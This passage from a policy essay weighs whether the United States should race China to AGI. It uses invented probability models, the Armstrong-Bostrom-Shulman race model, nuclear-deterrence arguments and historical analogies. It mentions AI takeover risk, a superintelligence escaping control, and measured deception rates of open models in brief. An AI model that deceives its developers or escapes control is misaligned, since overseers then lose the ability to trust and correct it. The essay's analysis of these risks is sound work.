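Graylin says Chinese AI companies compete with one another just to survive and don't coordinate against the United States. An American pause would not remove this main reason to hurry, so they would probably hold back only if their government made them.

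China's government has some of the tools it would need to restrain its AI companies. It reviews AI models before companies release them to the public, and its control over H200 chip purchases shows that it can limit the companies' computing power. But a review before release doesn't stop a company from training a dangerous system and using it internally. Graylin adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025. Beijing would have to watch its companies more closely than it did then.

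American restraint might also slow these companies by leaving them fewer advanced American models to copy. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models. The method is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Graylin doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

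If the American agencies are right that copying matters a great deal, China would slow down when American companies stopped producing better models to copy. So someone who believes that China gets most of its progress from American laboratories shouldn't also assume that it would advance just as fast without them. If Graylin is right, an American pause would slow China much less.

### How Beijing responded to a call to slow down

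China's response to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is the nearest thing to a direct test, but a poor one, because the essay combined a call for a slowdown with a call for restrictions on China. Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, and said that doing so globally would require cooperation with China. But he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

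Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered a question about the essay two days later. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest, and that all parties should work together, according to KPBS. He neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. He was objecting to how Amodei had described China, and a government that privately favoured a joint slowdown might have said the same.

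The state-run Global Times was harsher. Its editorial said the essay looked like concern for global security but was really a "Cold War playbook" designed to contain China. An editorial in state media is good evidence of what the Chinese government wants people to hear, but poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think about AGI or would accept in private.

The official line still affects how a real American offer would be received in China. Chinese officials who wanted to accept one would have to explain why it wasn't containment. The analyst Lizzi Lee asked what cooperation on safety would even look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that a slowdown on Amodei's terms would preserve the American lead.

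Other commentary in Chinese state media was milder. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná (2026) warns that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling. He doesn't describe proposals to slow down as containment.

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay warning that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, which threatened China's critical infrastructure. He also feared that AI in hostile hands would threaten its political and ideological security. The essay could support either prediction about China. If Chen mainly fears American AI, he has a reason to want China to catch up, but also less reason to hurry if the Americans stop.

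The columnist John Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, is more definite. He writes that Beijing takes many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington does, but considers runaway American AI an American problem and doesn't intend to slow its own progress to prevent it. He thinks China is running a marathon while the United States is running a sprint. He names no official who said this, so it is his interpretation of Chinese policy. The interpretation is plausible, since China's leaders may see little need to slow down while their own companies seem further from self-improving AI than American ones.

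### What might change if the US slowed down

China's response would depend on why it isn't racing now. If its leaders doubt that AGI is near, an American pause would give them little reason to start. But it might change their minds about AGI, since the United States would be unlikely to give up so much money over a technology it didn't believe in.

If China is holding back because it expects to lose, an American pause is more dangerous. Kwan Yee Ng, of the AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. A pause would improve their odds, so China might then start racing.

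China's leaders would be more likely to hold back if the US did so and they feared losing control of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe strong Chinese interest in cooperating on risks. In 2024 China's leaders proposed an AI security oversight system, and in 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. These steps demanded much less of China than giving up a chance to overtake the United States would. They show that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously enough to study them, but not how much they would give up to reduce them.

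The following numbers are invented, but they show how these possibilities combine. They concern a long American pause.

| What the Chinese government does if the US holds back | Chance of this | Chance that China then builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a secret race | 10% | 90% |
| Speeds up to overtake the US | 25% | 80% |
| Carries on as now | 40% | 50% |
| Holds back and restrains its companies | 25% | 10% |

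Together these give a q of about 52%. If we learned for certain that China had no secret AGI project, we would remove the first row and scale up the others, and q would fall only to about 47%. If we instead learned that a government inclined to carry on as now would restrain its companies, so that the 50% in the third row became 10%, q would fall to about 36%. At a 30% risk of takeover, racing is better in the simple model if q is above 41%, so only the second discovery would change the answer.

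Knowing whether China is racing today would therefore help less than both sides hope in deciding whether the United States should race. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about present Chinese policy, the United States might still do better by racing. And proof of a secret Chinese project wouldn't show that the United States should race if China were pursuing the project only because it feared an American one.

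### Has American policy changed what China does?

Opponents of racing often say, with some evidence, that the United States is creating the rival it fears. Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, then tightened the rules several times. Triolo says the controls sped China up, and points to Huawei's efforts to rebuild the country's whole chip supply chain. He adds that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits this. Schmidt had chaired an American commission that called for tighter controls in 2021. Graylin thinks the controls limited Chinese chipmakers in the short term but also hastened Chinese alternatives. Paraná describes a loop in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese advances encourage more restrictions.

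China wanted to make its own chips and lead in AI years before the US export controls of 2022, so the controls can't have caused those aims. It set up its first national chip fund in 2014. Its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, aimed to make most key components at home, and its 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

The export controls could still have made China pursue those aims faster. Before the controls, a Chinese company that wanted the best AI chips could buy them from Nvidia, so Chinese chipmakers struggled to find customers. Afterwards, it had a strong reason to buy from Huawei even if Huawei's chips were worse. China most likely set these aims on its own and pursued them somewhat more urgently because of the controls.

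But making chips at home isn't the same as racing to AGI. There is little evidence so far that American policy has changed Chinese leaders' minds about AGI, which one would need to show that it is starting an AGI race. The congressional commission called for its Manhattan Project in November 2024, and the White House published "Winning the Race" in July 2025. China's AI Plus initiative, released a month later, didn't mention AGI, and in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 China promised only to explore it.

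Sixteen months of loud American talk of a race produced no visible Chinese crash programme. This is evidence against both the claim that race rhetoric alone is enough to start a race and the claim that China was bound to race anyway. The rhetoric may still have an effect later, though. In 2025, Triolo thought that officials in Beijing had heard the American argument about decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought it through.

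It may also weaken people inside China who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that the plan made life very hard for those arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and at the same conference China's premier announced an action plan calling for safe and controllable AI. But if cautious officials and researchers are losing arguments in private, public documents might not show it for years.

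China has also built up industries that the United States didn't cut off, such as solar panels and batteries. Comparing its spending on those industries with its spending on chips could separate the two explanations. If chip spending rose no faster than spending on those industries after October 2022, the controls probably made little difference. A sharp rise in chip spending alone would suggest that the controls contributed to it.

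If US export controls were the main reason for China's policy of self-reliance, relaxing them to allow H200 sales should have weakened that policy, but Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chips. Perhaps it would have favoured Chinese chips in any case. Or perhaps the controls had convinced it that Washington could cut off its supply at any time, and one friendlier decision wasn't enough to change its mind.

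If that second possibility is right, American pressure could make China speed up without American restraint making it slow down again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on restraint slowing China down, and evidence that export controls backfired doesn't show that it would. No American government has yet tried holding back, so there is no direct evidence either way.

### Two misjudged rivals

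Americans have misjudged a rival's weapons programme before. They began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one. Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt of this in a letter of August 1939. In 1942 German officials decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb because they didn't expect it to be ready in time to affect the war. The Americans found out only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg.

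By late 1944 the Manhattan Project was enormous, and hardly anyone suggested stopping it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of that year because Germany had no bomb, but his colleagues carried on. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested their first bomb in July, and in August they used two against Japan.

Germany held back on the atomic bomb for its own reasons while the United States raced in secret. German physicists doubted that they could build a bomb in time, and Chinese advisers now have similar doubts about AGI. The case also suggests that proof that China wasn't racing might come too late to stop an American AGI project that already had its own budget, staff and military uses.

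The "missile gap" came from an American overestimate of the number of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about four years. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. In September 1961, helped by satellite photographs, analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four missiles in service, while the United States had dozens.

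The analysts had estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried hard, and many Americans took this as a forecast of how many it would build. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. People make a similar mistake about AI if they treat China's electricity supply, engineers and confident chief executives as proof that it is racing.

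But the Soviet Union held back only until it had a better missile, and by about 1970 it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Americans argued over whether they had caused this. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. Harold Brown, who held the same post under President Carter, complained in 1979 that the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut. People who disagree about what China would do are having much the same argument.

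American intelligence has also underestimated a rival. It gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. These errors are a good reason to doubt confident claims about a rival, whichever side of the dispute they support.

### Signs to watch

Some developments would be good evidence about q, particularly those that cost China something.

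| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state steers chips to one or two developers | The state limits the largest training runs |
| Foreign chips | Beijing suddenly lets leading developers buy all they can | Beijing keeps restricting purchases |
| Openness | The best models and research become secret | Companies keep publishing both |
| National plans | A plan sets a date and a budget for AGI | A law restricts the most capable systems |
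| Safety decisions | Officials ignore warnings to keep up | Officials stop a leading model at real commercial cost |
| An American pause | Chinese developers speed up | Beijing slows its developers too |

The first row comes from Triolo. China's planning agency approves AI data centres, and Triolo worries that it could decide the contest had come down to one or two companies and give them priority. This would be the clearest sign of a race, because ordinary companies would lose computing power they could have used to make money.

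Changes in openness are harder to interpret. Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models because the state wanted an advantage, because the companies wanted to charge for them, or because officials feared terrorists would use them. China's continued restrictions on foreign chips are only modest evidence of restraint, since it might also restrict them if it were preparing for a long contest.

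Only the last row measures q directly. OpenAI and other companies paused some of their work in 2026, but the pauses were short and the American government didn't order them, so Beijing had little to respond to. If Washington held its own developers back for a few months and offered to continue if China did the same, it could learn more than it can from Chinese speeches and plans. Beijing could cooperate for those months to get a longer American pause and then race later, so cooperation should lower the estimate of q without bringing it close to zero. If Chinese developers sped up during the pause and Beijing did nothing to stop them, people who favor holding back would have to raise their estimate considerably.

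## What would the US lose if China built AGI first?

The simple model gives Chinese-controlled AGI a value of 0.2, only a little better than an AI takeover. That value depends on the claims that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others and that Chinese domination would be terrible for Americans. If China built AGI first but couldn't dominate anyone with it, the United States might lose markets, influence and perhaps the ability to defend Taiwan, but it would keep its independence and could try to catch up.

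### From AGI to faster research

Most people could accept that some possible AI technology would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* calls the theoretical thesis. An army from the year 2200 would presumably defeat one from today. The dispute is about whether the first AGI would create such an advantage before other countries caught up. For that to happen, AGI would have to speed up research enormously, and rivals would have to fail to copy the results. The leader would then have to use its inventions to build better weapons in large numbers, and those weapons would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

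Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Supporters of racing seem to think that at some level N, AI lets its owner dominate anyone at level N − 1. But if progress is gradual, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 and still be unable to dominate one at level 29. To avoid domination, the follower then only has to stay close. That may be fairly easy if each advance takes more data and computing power than the last, because the leader has to fund each advance and the follower can learn from it.

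AI that speeds up AI research could widen a small lead, though. If the leader's AI makes research ten times faster and the follower's slightly older AI makes it five times faster, after a year the leader has made ten years of ordinary progress and the follower five. But if the follower's AI makes research nine times faster, the gap grows by only one year. How much the lead widens therefore depends on how steeply research speed rises with AI capability, which nobody knows. A leader that advanced very quickly would also be more likely to lose control of its AI, and then neither country would have the advantage.

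### Theft and imitation

A follower doesn't need to match the leader's research if it can copy the results. One widely used scale rates AI companies' security from one to five, and only a company at level five can withstand the best efforts of a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put today's companies at level two or three and doubt that quick fixes could get them to four or five. Katzke and Futerman point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They also warn that extreme secrecy could drive away talented researchers and concentrate the project in a few places that an enemy could attack.

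Countries can copy each other's AI advances without spying. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1 did better when it used more computing power to answer, and the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Graylin mentions Anthropic's Mythos, which attracted attention in 2026 for its hacking skills. Benchmarks soon showed that a publicly available OpenAI model did about as well. He also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years.

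If China were ahead, the United States would copy its work and could run it on more advanced chips than China has. So someone who thinks China could easily steal an American AGI should also doubt that China could keep its own AGI to itself. China might guard its secrets better, but its companies would first have to stop publishing so much of their work.

However, spying and imitation happen at human speed. A reader of the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that if AI made China's progress a hundred times faster, ideas wouldn't spread to the United States a hundred times faster. The gap, in years of ordinary progress, is the time copying takes multiplied by how many times faster than normal the leader is progressing.

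| Speed of the leader's progress | Gap if copying takes six months | Gap if copying takes one month |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months | 1 month |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 10 months |
| 100 times faster | 50 years | 8 years |

This is a good reply if the follower copies only finished inventions. If the follower steals the AI that makes them and has enough chips to run it, its own research speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. Securing that AI could therefore matter more than protecting all the leader's other secrets.

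### From research to economic and military power

The Forethought essay describes how a country might dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Today a country can't simply invest in having more workers, but with AGI it could, by building more chips and robots. More output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the larger of two economies would also grow faster. In the essay's simplest version, output at time *t* is

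Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. If one economy starts with an output of 2 and the other with 1, then by the time the larger has grown to 20, the smaller has reached only 1.8. With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the larger would still be just twice the size.

Forethought then weakens this argument. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a leader could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70% of world output, or China past half if China led in AI.

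Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to factories in Germany and elsewhere, so most of the new robots would be built abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading and gave up a lot of income as a result. It also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

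*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), simulated two competing economies under thousands of assumptions. In some runs the early lead faded, and in others it grew until the follower could no longer compete. An intelligence explosion was enough to make the lead grow but wasn't necessary, because wide use of AI can also produce data that improve the technology and profits that pay for more hardware. The follower can delay or prevent this dominance if it acts early, but it can do little about an intelligence explosion once it has begun. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that people keep control of it, so the model describes what might happen if everything else goes well.

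This result complicates the case for racing to AGI. China is good at putting AI to wide use, so it could in principle gain a lasting economic advantage even if the United States built AGI first.

Wealth and inventions also have to be turned into weapons before they add military power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed military power. On their view, a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance, because strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Military bureaucracy adds delay, so a lead of a few months could disappear before the armed forces could use it. Graylin writes that an AI model can take more than twelve months to get approval for the most sensitive American military work. He cites reports that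 planners of the recent operations against Iran used a model that was 20 months old.

Supporters of racing can answer that AGI would design the factories and that robots would build more robots. But existing factories would have to make the first of these robots, and by Graylin's figures China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations. So the need for mass production is a better reason to doubt that AGI would let the United States dominate China than that it would let China dominate the United States.

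### Could AGI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A country that wanted to dominate the United States would also have to overcome its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), thinks the argument for a decisive advantage fails here. The attacker would need either a first strike that left the United States unable to retaliate or a nearly perfect defence.

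A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse them. If the attacker had to destroy 300 weapons and had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would destroy them all only about 5% of the time. At 99.9% each, it would still fail about one time in four, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city.

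The defender can also make the task harder. It can use decoys, keep its command systems off any network, or choose where to move its launchers by tossing coins in private, since no AI, however capable, could predict the results without seeing them. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters. A missile shield wouldn't stop bombs delivered by smugglers or underwater drones. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

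Fearon uses North Korea to show that wealth counts for little against nuclear weapons. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States can't safely invade it. He compares war between ordinary armies to wrestling, in which strength usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake, and Americans would care a great deal about their independence.

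The best reply to Fearon's argument is that countermeasures take time. He admits that how quickly a country responded would depend on its politics and organisations. New submarines take years to build, and a superintelligent opponent might need only months to find a weakness. Fearon also sets aside some abilities, such as controlling leaders' minds, because a debate in which AGI can do anything can't help anyone choose a policy. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would lack such abilities. His argument is strong if China is a few years ahead and weaker if it is fifty years ahead.

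It also suggests that the United States could take a cheaper precaution than racing by making its nuclear forces harder to find and its command systems harder to hack. This would help no matter who built AGI first.

### A lead that is valuable but not decisive

Even without dominance, China could gain a lot by being first. Fearon thinks AGI could improve the targeting of ordinary missiles and help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Chinese companies might also take over markets that American companies now lead. These are good reasons to compete, but they justify accepting much less danger than the threat of permanent domination does.

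The simple model can show how much less. Suppose both countries will build AGI whatever happens, the risk of takeover is 20% if neither hurries, and racing raises the American chance of being first from 50% to 80%. If being first is decisive, keep the values of 1 for an American victory and 0.2 for a Chinese one. Racing is then worth it unless it adds more than about 23 percentage points to the risk of takeover. If being first isn't decisive, both countries soon have AGI, so let an American lead be worth 0.9 and a Chinese lead 0.7. The most extra risk that racing could justify then falls to about 6 points.

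The United States would still gain from policies that improved its position without adding danger, such as building power stations, hardening its bases in the Pacific and helping companies use AI well.

### Could the Communist Party make its rule permanent?

Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, when the ruling party split, when the economy failed, or when a foreign army invaded. *Situational Awareness* warned that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. The forum essay *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes Amodei giving a reason to expect this control to last. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and most people are willing to be only so inhumane. AI police and soldiers might have no such limits. AI could also read everyone's messages and warn the government of any plot. And if China had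 a decisive advantage, it wouldn't have to fear a foreign army.

This argument is plausible, but much of it concerns the Party's rule inside China, which the Party could entrench with AI that it copied, bought or built after the United States did. An American victory would prevent that only if the United States then overthrew the Chinese government or permanently denied it the technology. Permanent Party rule would matter most to Americans if China also became dominant, because they could then never recover from losing the race.

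### Would American control be much better?

American leaders also need people to carry out their orders. Katzke and Futerman compare AI systems with soldiers, who are supposed to refuse illegal commands. To be safe for democracy, superintelligence must put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A hurried, secret project has little time to decide what those principles are or to make sure the system follows them. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the governing board of the first AGI project would by default have the final say over its systems and any successors they built.

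Fearon goes further and doubts that racing for AGI would make sense if it gave its owner godlike powers, because no checks would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers. So the more decisive the advantage, the more Americans should worry about who in their own country would control it.

Forethought's account of economic dominance raises a similar problem. To keep American technology from spreading, the US government would have to stop companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks a small group that had seized power would find this easier than an elected government would. American dominance would then be easier to achieve under such a group, but also less welcome.

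The United States starts from a better position. In a forum thread that began in April 2025, Erich Grunewald pointed to its voters, courts, free press and non-profit organisations, any of which might stop someone from using early AGI to take power. China has much weaker versions of these or none at all. But the American institutions can help only while they still have some power over whoever controls the AI. If there is an even chance that they would fail, and if unaccountable American rule would be as bad for most Americans as Chinese rule, the value of American-controlled AGI falls from 1 to 0.6.

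### Might Chinese control be less bad than people assume?

That thread began when Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, wrote that it wasn't obvious whether to support the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) or the US government (USG). Some readers thought China would share the wealth from AGI more fairly. Others replied that its treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, suggested it would mistreat anyone in its power.

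*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, another forum essay, suggests that the average person might live fairly well, because a government that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to punish criticism. But it acknowledges that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed once they felt secure. It expects the greatest loss to be moral progress, because a society that allows disagreement is more likely to find and correct its mistakes. Taiwan does far better at this with much the same cultural heritage, so the essay attributes the problem to the Party's system of government rather than Chinese culture. It concludes that an American lead is better.

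In June 2026 another forum writer asked whether a Chinese victory would be much worse. The writer mainly argued that a party obsessed with staying in power would see a superintelligence as a potential rival, so it might be quicker than Washington to stop one that was escaping control. The writer also noted that Beijing had restricted purchases of American chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, both of which slow its AI companies.

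The writer also raised a serious objection to this argument. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded, Soviet officials had strong reasons to hide bad news. A Chinese engineer who noticed an AI misbehaving could tell superiors but would risk punishment for telling the public, so the warning would be useless if the superiors ignored it. Grunewald had made a similar point in 2025, citing China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19.

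Another reader objected that the essay neglected what the Party would do with AI that obeyed it. The Party could use such AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity better than officials can. The writer conceded that the essay was vague about this. This is the best objection to the essay's conclusion, because a party that wants power has good reason to build AI it can control.

A third reader expected the next American administration to be better than the current one. The United States can change its leaders at the next election, and most ways its government might misuse AGI depend partly on who is in office. This advantage would disappear if AGI arrived soon and its first owner could prevent the next transfer of power.

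None of these differences matters if people lose control of AGI. A misaligned system built in the US would be no better for Americans than one built in China. So some people who think it matters little which country builds AGI first may simply think that an AI takeover is likely.

### Are Chinese developers less careful?

One country might still be more likely than the other to lose control. In the 2025 thread, Jackson Wagner asked where China's equivalents of METR and the British and American AI safety institutes were. He also asked whether any Chinese company had published safety plans as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and whether any Chinese employees had resigned in protest. He suspected that much of what China calls AI safety research is about factual errors and politically unwelcome answers.

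Mitchell Porter answered by citing a May 2024 report by Concordia AI. Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier model safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 key research groups. It also found growing work on problems such as biological misuse and power-seeking. China has since launched its counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. Chinese safety research has grown, but it remains much smaller than the American and British effort.

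China regulates its AI companies more strictly than the US does. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world. American developers mostly set their own rules and can change them. Early in 2026, for instance, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. But China's rules apply mainly to models that the public can use.

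Tests of the models themselves don't clearly favour either country. Some people worry that training a model to repeat official falsehoods will make it better at deceiving its developers. The June 2026 essay looked for evidence of this and found none. In the latest comparison of open models it found, the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5 had the lowest rate of deception, at 14.5%. Two open models from OpenAI had rates of 47% and 59%. This is weak evidence about AGI, since the comparison left out the strongest American models and measured only one kind of bad behaviour.

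The worst known incident of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, happened at an American company. That doesn't show that American companies are more careless than Chinese ones, because American agents are more capable and outsiders might not hear about a similar incident at a Chinese laboratory.

China's position in the race could affect the risk more than its habits do. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* points out that because China is now behind, it would probably take only a narrow lead and would have to hurry to keep it. A single state project might hurry less than several competing companies, but it would also have fewer critics. Overall, the evidence suggests that a Chinese project would be somewhat riskier, but it doesn't justify treating American developers as safe and Chinese ones as reckless.

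### Which combinations favour racing?

The next table shows how high q, the chance that China builds AGI if the United States holds back, must be for racing to be better. As before, an American project has a 30% risk of takeover, and the United States comes first 80% of the time if it races. The risk of takeover if China builds AGI varies by column.

| What being first would mean | China is more careful (10% risk) | China is equally careful (30% risk) | China is less careful (50% risk) |
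|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance: American 1, Chinese 0.2 | 42% | 41% | 40% |
| Dominance, with Chinese control less bad: American 1, Chinese 0.6 | 64% | 53% | 47% |
| Dominance, with power concentrated at home: American 0.6, Chinese 0.2 | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| Only a valuable lead: American 0.9, Chinese 0.7 | Never better | 73% | 59% |

The case for racing is clearest in the first row, where being first is decisive, Chinese control is terrible and American control is good. The invented figures in the discussion of China's plans gave a q of about 52%. At that value, racing is better throughout the first row. In the other rows, it is better only if Chinese control is less bad and China is also less careful.

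How careful Chinese developers are hardly matters in the first row, because someone who thinks Chinese control would be nearly as bad as a takeover doesn't much care which happens. It matters a great deal in the last row, where a carefully built Chinese AGI would be tolerable. So people who fear Chinese carelessness more than Chinese rule have a different reason to race, and better safety practices in China could change their minds.

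People can decide whether to race without being sure that the first AGI would be decisive. Suppose one person gives each of the four steps, from faster research to the defeat of nuclear deterrence, a 60% chance if the earlier ones succeed, and another gives each step 90%. The first should put the chance of dominance at about one in eight, and the second at about two in three. If both accept the values in the first and last rows and think China would be equally careful, the first should race only if q is above 66%, and the second should race if it is above 48%. At a q of 52%, only the second would race.

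## Would a larger American lead make AGI safer?

Some supporters of racing think it would make AGI safer. They argue that a developer with a close rival has to hurry through the most dangerous stage, when its systems first reach or pass human ability. A developer that is far ahead can slow down at that stage, study what it has built, and still finish first. Aschenbrenner wanted a two-year lead partly for this reason.

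A larger American lead would make AGI safer only if the United States used it to slow down and work on safety. If the United States keeps going at full speed, Americans are hardly safer with China two years behind than two months behind. Trump said in September that he wanted to keep the American lead, but slowing down would shrink it.

### Where the extra time comes from

Suppose the United States could build AGI in 36 months and China in 45. If the United States spends its whole nine-month lead on safety, it finishes at about 45 months, just before China. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows the effect of changing each country's speed, with all figures in months.

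| What happens | US could build AGI after | China could build AGI after | American lead | AGI arrives if the US spends its whole lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes speed | 36 | 45 | 9 | 45 |
| The US speeds up | 24 | 45 | 21 | 45 |
| The US speeds up, and so does China | 24 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| China slows down | 36 | 57 | 21 | 57 |

If the United States uses its whole lead for safety work, it reaches AGI when China would have, so speeding up the United States alone adds no time before AGI. It does move the spare time to the end of development, when safety researchers can study nearly finished systems, which helps if their work depends on them. But if China copies American advances or speeds up in response, racing can widen the lead by three months and still bring AGI nine months closer. Slowing China down widens the lead and delays AGI.

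### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety rival developers would give up in order to win. A journal published the paper in 2016. The race goes like this:

1. Each team has some level of skill, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
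3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a working AI. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

For example, suppose American skill is 1, Chinese skill is 0.7 and enmity is 0.5, and both countries know this. If the United States takes every precaution, its score is 0, and China can win with any safety level below 0.7. Winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to China, while an American win is worth only 0.5, so China takes fewer precautions and the United States has to respond.

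If the United States lowers its safety to 0.6, its score is 0.4. To beat that, China would have to lower its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to China. Letting the United States win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to China, so it no longer gains by competing. The United States wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5, the United States could take every precaution and still win. With the original lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would be 70%.

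Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the average risk of disaster over all possible levels of skill. These are the results when μ is 1.

| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Every team knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
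| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Extra teams increase the risk here because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But they can reduce it if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners, since the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that doesn't need to cut corners. For two very hostile teams that know each other's skill, raising μ to 2, which makes skill matter more, cuts the risk from 67% to 42%.

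Surprisingly, the race in the model is safest when no team knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners to stay ahead. Without that knowledge, each team has to consider that it may be adding risk to a race it would have won anyway. This complicates any agreement between the two countries, because each would have to learn a lot about the other's projects to check compliance. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

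Several of the model's assumptions don't fit the United States and China. In the model, somebody always builds AI, so the two sides can't agree to stop. A team with a large enough lead can make its system perfectly safe, whereas a real leader might work on alignment for two years and still not know how to control AGI. Skill doesn't spread between the model's teams, but China can copy American methods. The teams also know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, which real governments don't.

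The model also assumes that the leader gains nothing by winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety. A real government might prefer to stay as far ahead as possible and use the extra progress for weapons or economic growth.

Competition inside each country also limits how long the leading company can slow down. If one American company is a month ahead of another and both are nine months ahead of China, the leader can delay for only a month before losing its lead, unless a law or an agreement slows both American companies down.

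### How far ahead is the United States?

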